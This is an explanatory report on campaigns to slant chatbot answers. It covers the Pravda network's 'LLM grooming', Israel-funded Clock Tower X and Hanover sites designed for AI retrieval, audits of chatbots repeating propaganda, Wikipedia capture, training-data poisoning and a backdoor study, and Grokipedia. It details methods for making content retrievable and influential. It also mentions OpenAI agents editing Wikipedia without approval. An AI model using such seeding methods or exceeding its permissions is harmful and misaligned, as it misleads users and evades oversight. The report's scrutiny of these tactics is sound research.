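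Hardly anyone reads these sites. NewsGuard put the main English site at fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. Because the sites publish so much for so few readers, researchers suspected that they were meant for machines, and the American Sunlight Project called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), calls this aim almost certain. The English site also publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers copy all of them quickly.

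The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Many ordinary websites publish sitemaps so that search engines can find them. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and publishing 10,000 articles a day would impress funders even if no chatbot retrieved any of them.

### Clock Tower X and "GPT framing"

The purpose of the Israeli sites is easier to establish because the contract behind them is public. In August 2025, Havas Media, an advertising group working for Israel, signed it with Clock Tower X, a firm led by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for a time. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires firms that do political work for foreign governments to register with the US Justice Department and file their contracts.

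Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported that the firm was to deliver "GPT framing results" through websites and other content. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, took the phrase to mean influencing how models such as ChatGPT frame a topic. Parscale later confirmed that he was trying to influence chatbots, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. He said that he was correcting false claims by Iran and that his public filings showed his commitment to transparency.

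The clause is part of a larger publicity contract. At least 80% of the content had to suit young adults on TikTok, YouTube and similar platforms, and the paid campaigns had to reach 50 million impressions a month. The contract also required search engine optimization and placing Israel's messages with Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how the team designed the sites. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it picked up the sites' content. The platform did so most often when the text was well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organised. *FlippedRAG* uses an imitation retriever in a similar way. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system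 directly, but a client can make its facts "eligible" for retrieval.

Reporters have counted nine to 11 sites at different times. Each has its own subject, and none looks like a government site at first glance. Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Paxpoint describes Israel's commitment to peace, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. After the war with Iran began, the firm added Truth About Iran. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, found that the campaign presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader as the inevitable outcome of a conflict Iran had started in 1979.

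Israel has since funded a second such project. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which the American advertising firm Piro runs. The institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month. Every headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "How Much Palestinian Land Has Israel Taken?", and the site includes a file that makes it easier for language models to read. Such headlines should help the articles rank higher in embedding search and, going by Wan and colleagues' experiment, make the model more likely to rely on them.

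### From $6 million to $46.5 million

| When | What the filings and reports show |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | $6 million for four months, or $1.5 million a month |
| December 2025 | An update raises the contract to $9 million |
| May 2026 | Clock Tower X has received more than $15 million |
| June 2026 | A payment schedule lists $4.5 million a month from April to October, $31.5 million in all |
| July 2026 | Drop Site News reports a total of $46.5 million |

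The first figure comes from O'Dwyer's (2025), a public relations trade publication, and the second from Sludge. The Intercept (2026) found the third in a federal filing, and Clock Tower X (2026) filed the payment schedule. The reported total equals the $15 million already received plus the seven scheduled payments. If the $15 million included the April payment, the total would count it twice.

It is also misleading to describe the whole amount as spending on chatbots, as the headline *Israel funded $46.5M campaign to influence AI responses on Gaza war* (Gökmen, 2026) does. The June schedule labels every payment "Digital Advertising". According to The Intercept, the money bought, among other things, a mass-texting campaign and more than $500,000 in advertising through Salem. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the contract covers messaging and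 advertising as well as work on chatbots. None of these sources gives the websites' share of the money. Havas's two invoices for the Hanover project came to $1 million, so a site of this kind can cost far less than $46.5 million.

### Which chatbots cited the sites

Parscale's team told Axios in April 2026 that popular AI systems were using information from its sites, but declined to provide data. Axios then searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and couldn't get a citation either.

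Drop Site News, an investigative outlet critical of Israel's conduct in Gaza, had more success in July. Its article *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* reports that Perplexity answered "Yes" when asked whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, with Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the earlier reporters tried different chatbots, and the sites had several more months to enter search indexes before July.

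The Perplexity answer shows that a page written for Israel can reach the model, but Perplexity might have said "Yes" without it. Testing whether the page changed the answer would require asking the same question many times with Allyvia blocked and many times with it allowed. Perplexity could do this easily, but an outsider could only approximate it. The question also matched Allyvia's subject almost exactly. Most people who ask about Israel will ask broader questions, where Allyvia competes with every major news organisation.

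The Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for military restraint in US foreign policy, publishes Responsible Statecraft and carries the Drop Site article on its website. Its position gives it a reason to stress Israeli influence on Americans. Parscale has a commercial reason to claim success, especially since the Washington Examiner reports that his contract measures performance partly by "sentiment movement" in the audience. Both sides benefit if people think the campaign works, though they disagree about whether it is legitimate.

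### How an answer loses the sponsor's name

Every Clock Tower X site carries a notice at the bottom of the page, required by FARA, that the firm distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. Visitors to Allyvia can therefore find out who paid for it, but people who read the same argument in a chatbot's answer may not.

The footer line naming the sponsor can be lost at several points before the user sees an answer. Software that prepares web pages for an index often discards footers, along with menus and advertisements, because they are mostly repeated text. If the footer survives, the system may split the page into passages, leaving the sponsor's name in a different passage from the argument. A user's question about military cooperation resembles the argument much more than a legal notice, so the retriever will pick the passage without the notice. Even if the notice reaches the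 model, the model may omit it from a short answer because the user didn't ask who runs the site. The user then sees only a link with the name of an unfamiliar organisation.

Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the connection with Israel, but Perplexity and Copilot didn't. Chatbots can therefore pass on the disclosure, at least when a question names the site. A question about Israel in general is a harder test because it doesn't direct attention to the site. According to *Israel is paying millions to influence what AI tells you about Gaza*, the Indian news site Siasat's account of the investigation, chatbots usually omit the disclosure when they cite these sites.

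Clock Tower X meets its legal duty by labelling the page, but chatbot companies have no duty to repeat the label. The U.S. Department of Justice's public register, which by August 2026 listed dozens of recent filings of the campaign's material, does help reporters and researchers. Nothing similar exists for the Pravda network. An operator could also use the register to find registered foreign agents' websites and mark them in its index, so that the sponsor's name stays attached to every passage.

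### Four tests with four failure rates

Most of the measurements concern Russian claims, and they range from 5% to 33%.

NewsGuard's March 2025 report had the highest rate of repeated false claims and received the most attention. Its staff tested 15 false claims from the Pravda network on ten chatbots, using three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of responses, debunked them in about 48%, and gave no useful answer in the rest.

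Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots on 22 April 2025. They asked 13 questions, including five adapted from NewsGuard's report, repeated each one in several sessions in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim.

Demos, a British think tank, ran the third test. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported it in July, and Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian summary of that report, gives the numbers. Demos took 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice and asked five models about them in English, French and German. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, set up the foundation in 2021, and it is under EU and US sanctions. In 16.6% of cases, the answers used the foundation's material in a way that could spread propaganda, for example by repeating it uncritically.

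For the fourth test, NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that chatbots debunked the stories roughly three-quarters of the time.

| Test | Questions | Chatbots or models | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims, each put three ways | 10 | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
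| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, answered yes or no | 4 | Answers that confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives in three languages | 5 | Answers that could spread the propaganda | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30, in English | Several popular chatbots | Answers that did not debunk the story | About 25% |

### Why the results differ

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between the results of the first two tests, which took place within a few months of each other. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a propagandist. A chatbot that agrees to write a misleading article on request has a safety problem, but the article is little evidence of what ordinary users see. Alyukov's team asked plain questions such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and required a yes or no. The NPR questions were harder in one respect,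 because at least some of them assumed the falsehood. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all the chatbots recognized the error.

The failure rates also depend on how the answers were scored. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard counted some answers as failures even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. They also complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of prompts or its coding rules, so nobody can rescore the answers and see how far the 33% would fall. The NPR figure in the table counts every answer that fell short of a debunking, including some that may have challenged the story in part. Google similarly objected that many "failed" responses gave users helpful context and links.

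The choice of models also affects the results. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included smaller products, while Alyukov's team chose four of the most widely used. Demos's models included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, and small models are generally more easily influenced by false text. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT.

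All four samples are smaller than they look. The 5% result has a standard error of about 1 percentage point if its 416 answers are treated as independent. But those answers came from asking 13 questions repeatedly, and with a sample size of 13 the standard error is about 6 points. For NPR's 30 questions, it is about 8 points. With a slightly different choice of claims, any of these tests could have produced a noticeably different result.

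The share of debunked claims rose from about 48% in the first NewsGuard test to about 75% in the second. Chatbots probably have improved, and the later result is more impressive because the stories were too recent for most models to have learned about them in training. But the claims, the wording and the list of chatbots all changed between the tests, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

NewsGuard sells ratings of how reliable sources are, so it benefits from alarm about unreliable ones. That incentive is a reason to want its prompts published. It also makes the 2026 result more credible, because NewsGuard helped produce this mostly reassuring finding.

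### Do data voids or propagandists deserve the blame?

Alyukov's team also recorded when the chatbots linked to a Pravda site. They did so in 34 answers, or 8%. The researchers' counts by type of question work out as follows:

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
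| Specific to Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The researchers conclude that the links come from data voids, and they find little evidence of successful grooming. They argue that if Russia had influenced the models broadly, Pravda links should also appear in answers to general questions. An ordinary user would encounter the disinformation only after asking a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and only if the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

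This is good evidence that the Pravda network doesn't dominate answers about the war. It is weaker evidence that manipulation isn't the cause, because seeding works by filling data voids. Someone who invents a story about 13 laboratories in Armenia creates a void, as the makers of the Apollo-9 segment did with their wristband. Alyukov and colleagues answer that a network exploiting voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at any, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out deliberate targeting.

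Pravda links also explain few of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to Pravda. Its errors must have had another source, such as other web pages, its learned knowledge or a tendency to agree with the question. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a claim. The other answers with a Pravda link usually cautioned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, though about a third of them presented Pravda as one of several "conflicting reports".

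Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 links, which appeared in 27% of its answers. Microsoft's products also did badly in other tests. Copilot cited Clock Tower X's sites in Drop Site's test. In NPR's test, Bing's AI summaries failed to debunk most of the false stories, while Google's usually succeeded. Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers were grounded in search results. The tests are too few and too different to rank companies, but they are consistent with the idea that an operator's choice of sources matters at least as much as what propagandists publish. ChatGPT had also drawn on Bing's index but never linked to Pravda in the 2025 audit, so the difference is probably in how each company ranks or filters the index's results.

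In NPR's comparison with ordinary search, chatbots left a false story wholly unchallenged less often than search engines returned a first page whose relevant links were all false. But the AI summaries above search results did so more often. People who switch from search to a chatbot may therefore be somewhat better protected from this kind of falsehood.

These tests count false claims, so they don't cover the kind of content Clock Tower X publishes, which Siasat describes as largely opinions, half-truths and disputed points. Hervé Letoqueux, who heads the counter-disinformation group Check First, told Drop Site that the sites could be useful for "damage control" on questions such as whether Israel is committing genocide, because chatbots tend to present several perspectives and could repeat the Israeli one as one side of the debate. Measuring this effect would require tracking how answers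 lean across many related questions, as *DiscourseFlip* (Gong et al.) did in the laboratory. Nobody seems to have done this for a real state campaign.

### Counting citations of state media

Other studies count how often chatbots cite state media, whether or not the chatbots repeat false claims. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and found Russian state-attributed sources in about 18% of answers. Some of those sources were under EU sanctions. A citation can be harmless, or even useful, if the user wants to know what the Russian government claims.

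The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that advocates tougher policies towards Iran, Russia and China, reported a much higher figure: 57% of answers cited state-aligned media. That number depends heavily on which outlets count. Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera, for example, but the channel also has reporters in places where few other broadcasters do. If Al Jazeera is classed with RT, the Kremlin's foreign broadcaster, a link to Al Jazeera's war reporting counts as exposure to propaganda. A definition based on state funding alone would also include the BBC World Service. FDD's policy views give it a reason to prefer a broad definition, so the 57% is best read as the share of answers that cited outlets on FDD's list.

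Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, asked chatbots directly for material from RT and Sputnik, two Russian outlets under EU sanctions. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* reports that these three chatbots supplied summaries, links and verbatim excerpts in tests in June and August 2026. Gemini and Mistral's chatbot resisted at first but provided material after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. The tests measured compliance with sanctions rather than covert slanting, since people who ask for RT by name know what they are getting. Meta's refusal suggests that an operator can keep a known outlet out of its chatbot's answers.

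### Training data and live retrieval

Blocking a domain removes it from a chatbot's search results at once, but doesn't affect what the model learned from that domain in training. In its audit, DFRLab looked for state propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

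This is rapid growth from almost nothing. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles appeared in the same release, they would make up about one page in 50,000. Developers also filter and deduplicate the archive before training. DFRLab still expects the articles to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, where there is little other coverage.

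To test whether archived propaganda was in a model's training data, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue the text. They used the base version, which Meta had not yet trained to hold conversations. They chose older articles because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
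|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about US laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian campaign Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Empty pages, because the crawler couldn't run the code that loads the text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, of a kind that Glassbridge sites carry | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

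Being in the archive was not enough, since thousands of Doppelgänger pages left no trace that DFRLab could find. A model that can complete an RT article also won't necessarily present its claims as true. It may have learned many articles that refute them, and later training affects which articles it draws on when someone asks a question.

Common Crawl also captured the Israeli sites 912 times between January and June 2026, including two captures in January and 376 in May, according to Siasat's account of the Drop Site investigation. Siasat reports that about 85% of the sites' pages were archived, compared with 2.5% for the Russian network. The Israeli figure is high partly because the sites have few pages. Claude and ChatGPT showed no sign of having been trained on the sites, although both could still cite them after a live search.

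Both DFRLab and Drop Site mention an October 2025 study by Anthropic and others in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. Getting a model to favour a country across thousands of differently worded questions is much harder, and the study doesn't show that 250 blog posts could do it.

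There is better evidence that a state can influence what models learn in training when it controls much of the text in a language. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. China has this advantage because it has controlled its own press for decades. A few hundred English-language articles about Israel, or even 40,000 from Pravda, can't easily match that.

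## Wikipedia capture and its passage into AI answers

A government or company that wants chatbots to repeat its version of a subject can try to change Wikipedia instead of building new websites, since many chatbots already use Wikipedia as a source. Reporters and researchers have documented several efforts to slant Wikipedia articles, but there is much less evidence that such edits change chatbots' answers.

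### Why Wikipedia is worth the effort

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles without giving a real name, and an edit that survives benefits from the site's reputation. Wikipedia has 67 million articles in more than 300 languages and up to 15 billion page views a month, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). It also does well in ordinary search, which many chatbots use to find pages. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) estimates from data by the search-marketing company Ahrefs that Wikipedia ranks for about 45.6 million search phrases. Deccan Chronicle's *Wikipedia In The Age of AI* reports that another Ahrefs study found ChatGPT cites Wikipedia more than any other source.

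Wikipedia's text also reaches chatbots by other routes. Its licence lets other websites copy the articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, sells companies a feed of the content. Developers also train models on the articles. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, say that common training collections give Wikipedia two to five times the weight of ordinary web text. A slanted edit can outlast its removal from Wikipedia because other sites and training sets may keep the old version.

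### One editor and the Al Jazeera articles

Someone has captured a Wikipedia article when they decide what it includes and other editors can't, or don't, reverse their decisions, and persistence may be enough to achieve this. In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a national security site, Ashley Rindsberg and Toby Dershowitz report that an account named Cinaroot wrote more than 40% of the current text of Wikipedia's main article on the Al Jazeera Media Network, which Qatar funds. The account also wrote 68.2% of the article on the "Al Jazeera effect", the idea that the network made Arab media more democratic.

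Many of Cinaroot's edits moved or removed information, so they needed no false statements:

| Date | Edit |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Moved four Arab governments' 2017 demand for Al Jazeera's closure from the top of an article to a section on controversies |
| November 2023 | Removed the names of senior Qatari figures from the opening of the main article |
| June 2024 | Removed the "state media" label from the article on Al Jazeera English |
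| January 2026 | Deleted about 6,500 words by another editor on the network's funding, governance and editorial policy |

Wikipedia's public edit history records all of this. Rindsberg and Dershowitz strongly suspect that the Cinaroot account serves Qatar, but they concede that no public evidence links it to the government, Al Jazeera or a contractor. One of their clues is that Cinaroot paid $37 to read an academic paper, but a keen volunteer might do the same. Dershowitz works for FDD, the think tank that counted state-aligned sources in chatbot answers, so he isn't a neutral observer of Qatar.

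The capture also seems less complete than the two writers suggest. They say that Wikipedia has softened its description of Al Jazeera as "primarily funded by Qatar", yet they quote almost the same words from the current article. A chatbot that used the article as a source would still have the information that Qatar funds Al Jazeera.

### Paid editing through intermediaries

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, reported that the PR firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit clients' Wikipedia pages without disclosing it. Its newsletter on the story, *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, quotes a former PR employee: "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

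Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* reports allegations that the subcontractors buried references to critical reporting about Qatar before the 2022 World Cup and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. They also allegedly removed evidence that a billion-dollar project funded by the Gates Foundation had failed, and promoted one side in Libya's divided government.

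Wikipedia's terms require paid editors to disclose who is paying them. Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations goes further, telling its members not to edit a client's entry except to remove vandalism, according to Ethical Marketing News' *CIPR raises concerns over PR firms unethical editing of Wikipedia*. The Bureau's reporting identifies a firm, its clients and its method, which makes it much stronger than the case against Cinaroot. Rindsberg and Dershowitz treat Portland's work for Qatar as a precedent, but that work doesn't show who runs the Cinaroot account.

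Elon Musk later endorsed a post on X claiming that the investigation had exposed Wikipedia as corrupt. In *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, the Bureau called this a complete distortion and said the investigation had shown how difficult it is to make paid edits that break the rules. Some edits still got through. In *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, says that blatant changes are easy to spot, but small ones make a narrative seem credible because people hardly notice them.

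### Pravda links and Estonian birthplaces

An editor can also slant an article through its references. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the Finnish group Check First found 1,907 links to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. The pages were in 44 languages, but 79% of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in the English edition. About one Wikipedia article in 40,000 contained such a link.

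Nobody has shown who added the links or why. DFRLab calls the pattern strategic but doesn't identify the editors. Many of the Ukrainian pages recorded Russian military losses, which a Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to promote. Some editors probably cited whatever news page they found. Even so, a chatbot can repeat a claim that originated in Russian state media and show the user only Wikipedia as the source.

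Editors changed the birthplace from Estonia to the "Estonian Soviet Socialist Republic" in more than 600 English-language Wikipedia biographies of people born between 1940 and 1991, according to a *Le Monde* report cited in *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data* (Frolova, 2026). A user called Gigman spent long hours on these edits in December 2025, starting with the biography of the politician Kaja Kallas. The Estonian journalist Ronald Liive called the edits an attempt to rewrite his country's history.

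The Wikimedia Foundation replied that volunteers had reached a consensus on the wording over six weeks. Russian involvement is still only suspected. Editors also have real grounds to disagree about the wording, because the Soviet Union ruled Estonia in those years but many governments never recognised the annexation. A chatbot asked where Kallas was born could say Estonia or the Soviet Union, and a reader might not realise that the choice was political.

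### Small editions and separate copies

A group can take over an entire language edition of Wikipedia if few people edit it. A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition for about a decade, until 2020, and promoted nationalist accounts of history. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill call this "governance capture" in a 2024 study cited by Brazilek and colleagues. Administrators can block users and lock pages, so a group in control can use Wikipedia's usual protections against its critics.

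Editors who make their own copy of Wikipedia can change its content without persuading Wikipedia's volunteers. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) examines a Russian copy whose editors most often added sources connected to the Russian government or the administrations of occupied territories. The sources they deleted most often were Ukrainian government websites. They also tended to replace names such as "Donetsk Oblast" with the Kremlin's "Donetsk People's Republic". However, chatbots may rarely retrieve this copy.

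### How long slanted edits survive

Wikipedia has several defences against bad edits. Editors must support claims with reliable sources, and volunteers can restrict a contentious article to established accounts. Bots need the community's approval. However, the Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had edited without it, almost always on test pages (*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026).

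Some evidence suggests that these defences work on prominent subjects. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) reports interviews with editors of English-language articles about the war in Ukraine. The researchers found no clear sign of a Russian information operation there in 2022 and 2023. Some accounts requested edits, but they often cited Russian state media, which the community doesn't consider reliable. The researchers acknowledge that Russia may instead not have tried, or that the editors may have assumed good faith too readily.

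Little-watched articles are a different matter. The number of answers an edit affects is roughly

affected answers = n × t × r × c

where n is the number of questions people ask about the subject each day, t is the number of days the edit lasts, r is the share of answers for which the model receives the edited passage, and c is the share of those answers that the edit changes. An edit that lasts an hour on a subject with 1,000 questions a day is in place for about 42 questions. If it lasts two years on a subject with ten questions a day, it is in place for 7,300. With r and c equal, the obscure article is the better target by far.

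Wikipedia may also lose some of the people who check edits. The Wikimedia Foundation estimated in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more views than other articles after ChatGPT launched. The evidence that they also received fewer edits was inconclusive.

### From the article to the answer

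No published study seems to have followed a real Wikipedia edit into a live chatbot's answer. The nearest experiment is Lewis and colleagues' test with copies of Wikipedia from 2016 and 2018. But Wikipedia was the tested system's only source, and the questions had short factual answers. A chatbot searching the web will usually find other pages as well.

Where a passage appears in an article probably affects whether the model receives it. If someone asks "What is Al Jazeera?", the opening of the article closely matches the question, so moving criticism further down makes the model less likely to receive it. The same edit would matter little if someone asked which governments had demanded Al Jazeera's closure, because the moved sentence would still match that question well.

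Rindsberg and Dershowitz say that Google, ChatGPT and Perplexity draw heavily on Wikipedia when asked about Al Jazeera, but they don't report testing whether Cinaroot's edits changed the answers. DFRLab tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and none warned users about the Pravda network or refused to direct users to it. The chatbots could have found the Pravda sites without Wikipedia, so the test doesn't show whether the links on Wikipedia affected their answers.

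A better test would be easy to run because Wikipedia keeps every version of every article. Researchers could ask a model the same questions many times using the version from before an edit, do the same with the version from after it, and compare the answers. Repeating the test with other web pages included would show how much Wikipedia still influences the answers when it isn't the only source.

### What the animal-welfare study measured

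Brazilek and colleagues come closest to studying a real editing campaign's effect on models. They examine Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The group made 125 edits on 115 pages. In their abstract, Brazilek and colleagues ask whether volunteers can shape how AI systems discuss animal welfare "just by editing Wikipedia", and answer yes.

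The experiments used the edits as training documents. The first used a method called TrackStar to compare how training on a document would change a model's weights with how training on a question would change them. If the two changes are similar, the document counts as influential for that question. The second gave a small model extra training on 118 of the group's sections and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia, then used a method called MAGIC to estimate how the model's predictions would change if each document were left out.

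| Measure | Questions about animal welfare | General questions about the same organisations and people |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar: the group's share of the five most influential sections (chance is 50%) | 68% | 52% |
| MAGIC: the group's sections among the ten most influential documents | 10 in all five runs | 4 to 6 |

The third experiment measured perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

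where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On the animal-welfare text, the original model scored 11.9, a model trained on the random text scored 12.4, and a model trained on the volunteers' text scored 8.4.

These results show that a model trained on text about animal welfare gets better at predicting such text, as one would expect. MAGIC compared the volunteers' sections with random Wikipedia text, so any sourced writing about battery cages might have done as well. According to the abstract, the perplexity test used held-out text, but the methods section describes testing the models on the same sets of sections used to train them.

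The study provides no evidence about whether a search-connected chatbot would find the edited section or repeat it. No chatbot in the study searched for a page, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot says in conversation. They call TrackStar's results "retrieval attribution", which is easy to misread because the term here means finding influential training documents.

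Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already influenced leading models, and estimate that the effect in those models would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. The estimate compares the amounts of text used in the models' original training. But in the MAGIC experiment, the volunteers' sections made up half of the documents in the extra training. If the 118 sections average 300 tokens and each counts nine times, the weighting the researchers assume, they would make up about one token in 47 million of a 15-trillion-token training set. The researchers reply that news reports and press releases repeat much of the same information. That may be true, but the model could then have learned it without the edits.

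All the researchers work with animal-welfare organisations, and one belongs to the editing group. They disclose this and say the edits follow Wikipedia's rules and survived ordinary review. A coordinated group can shift an article's emphasis without breaking any rule, so someone looking only for violations would miss much of this kind of influence.

### Grokipedia's content

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Musk said it would far exceed Wikipedia in breadth, depth and accuracy. xAI also owns a chatbot that can cite Grokipedia, and other companies' chatbots cite it too. xAI can therefore influence answers outside its own product, which it can't do through Grok's source settings.

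Much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found in *What did Elon change?* (2025) that Grokipedia was much more likely to adapt Wikipedia's short or lower-rated articles directly than its best ones. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 pairs of articles drawn from Wikipedia's most frequently edited pages. Grokipedia had extensively rewritten 66% of the Wikipedia articles.

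The researchers found that the two encyclopedias' news sources had a similar political leaning overall, and that both drew on left-leaning outlets. Grokipedia cited more right-leaning outlets on religion, history, literature and art. Its rewritten articles also used fewer references. Law, however, counted more reference links on Grokipedia, with 68 a page compared with Wikipedia's 40. The samples probably explain the difference, because Law chose pages at random and an average Wikipedia page has far fewer references than a heavily edited one.

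Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for a more personal kind of favour. They compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 US politicians, using a classifier that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. Each biography's lean is the average probability of support for conservatives minus the average for liberals. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Grokipedia's lean differed from Wikipedia's by about

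shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where ideology runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal voting record to +1 for the most conservative. A Republican at +0.5 gets a shift of 0.18 to the right. The shift is zero at about −0.3, and politicians further left than that read as more liberal on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

This pattern looks more like a habit of describing politicians in their own supporters' terms than support for one party, although the constant of 0.067 is a general shift to the right. The researchers checked for favouritism by comparing Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 with Republicans in similar races without its money. The 27 in the first group shifted by 0.172 and the 31 in the second by 0.156, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would have missed a small amount of favouritism, and the classifier can't reliably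 distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their positions.

### Who edits Grokipedia, and which chatbots cite it

Outsiders can't capture a Grokipedia article by persistent editing, because Grok decides which changes to accept. By February 2026 Grok was also submitting most of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026) found that reviews stopped around 24 April. By August more than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, and as far as the researchers could tell, no entry had changed in over three months. xAI could change the encyclopedia when it chose to, as it did on 14 March when it rewrote articles in bulk, but readers had no working way to correct it.

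Chatbots cite Grokipedia often relative to how few people visit it. In March 2026 Law counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, using data from Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking such citations. Wikipedia had about 70 times as many citations as Grokipedia, but 1,615 times as many visits from search. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited Grokipedia the most, while Copilot and Gemini cited it far less. The totals depend on which questions Ahrefs asks the chatbots.

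In an earlier Ahrefs test of 13.6 million ChatGPT prompts, Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 answers, or about 1.9%, and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million, or 21%. The Verge reported these figures, and beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reproduces the report. An analyst told The Verge that Google's AI Overviews usually cite Grokipedia as a supplement to other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first.

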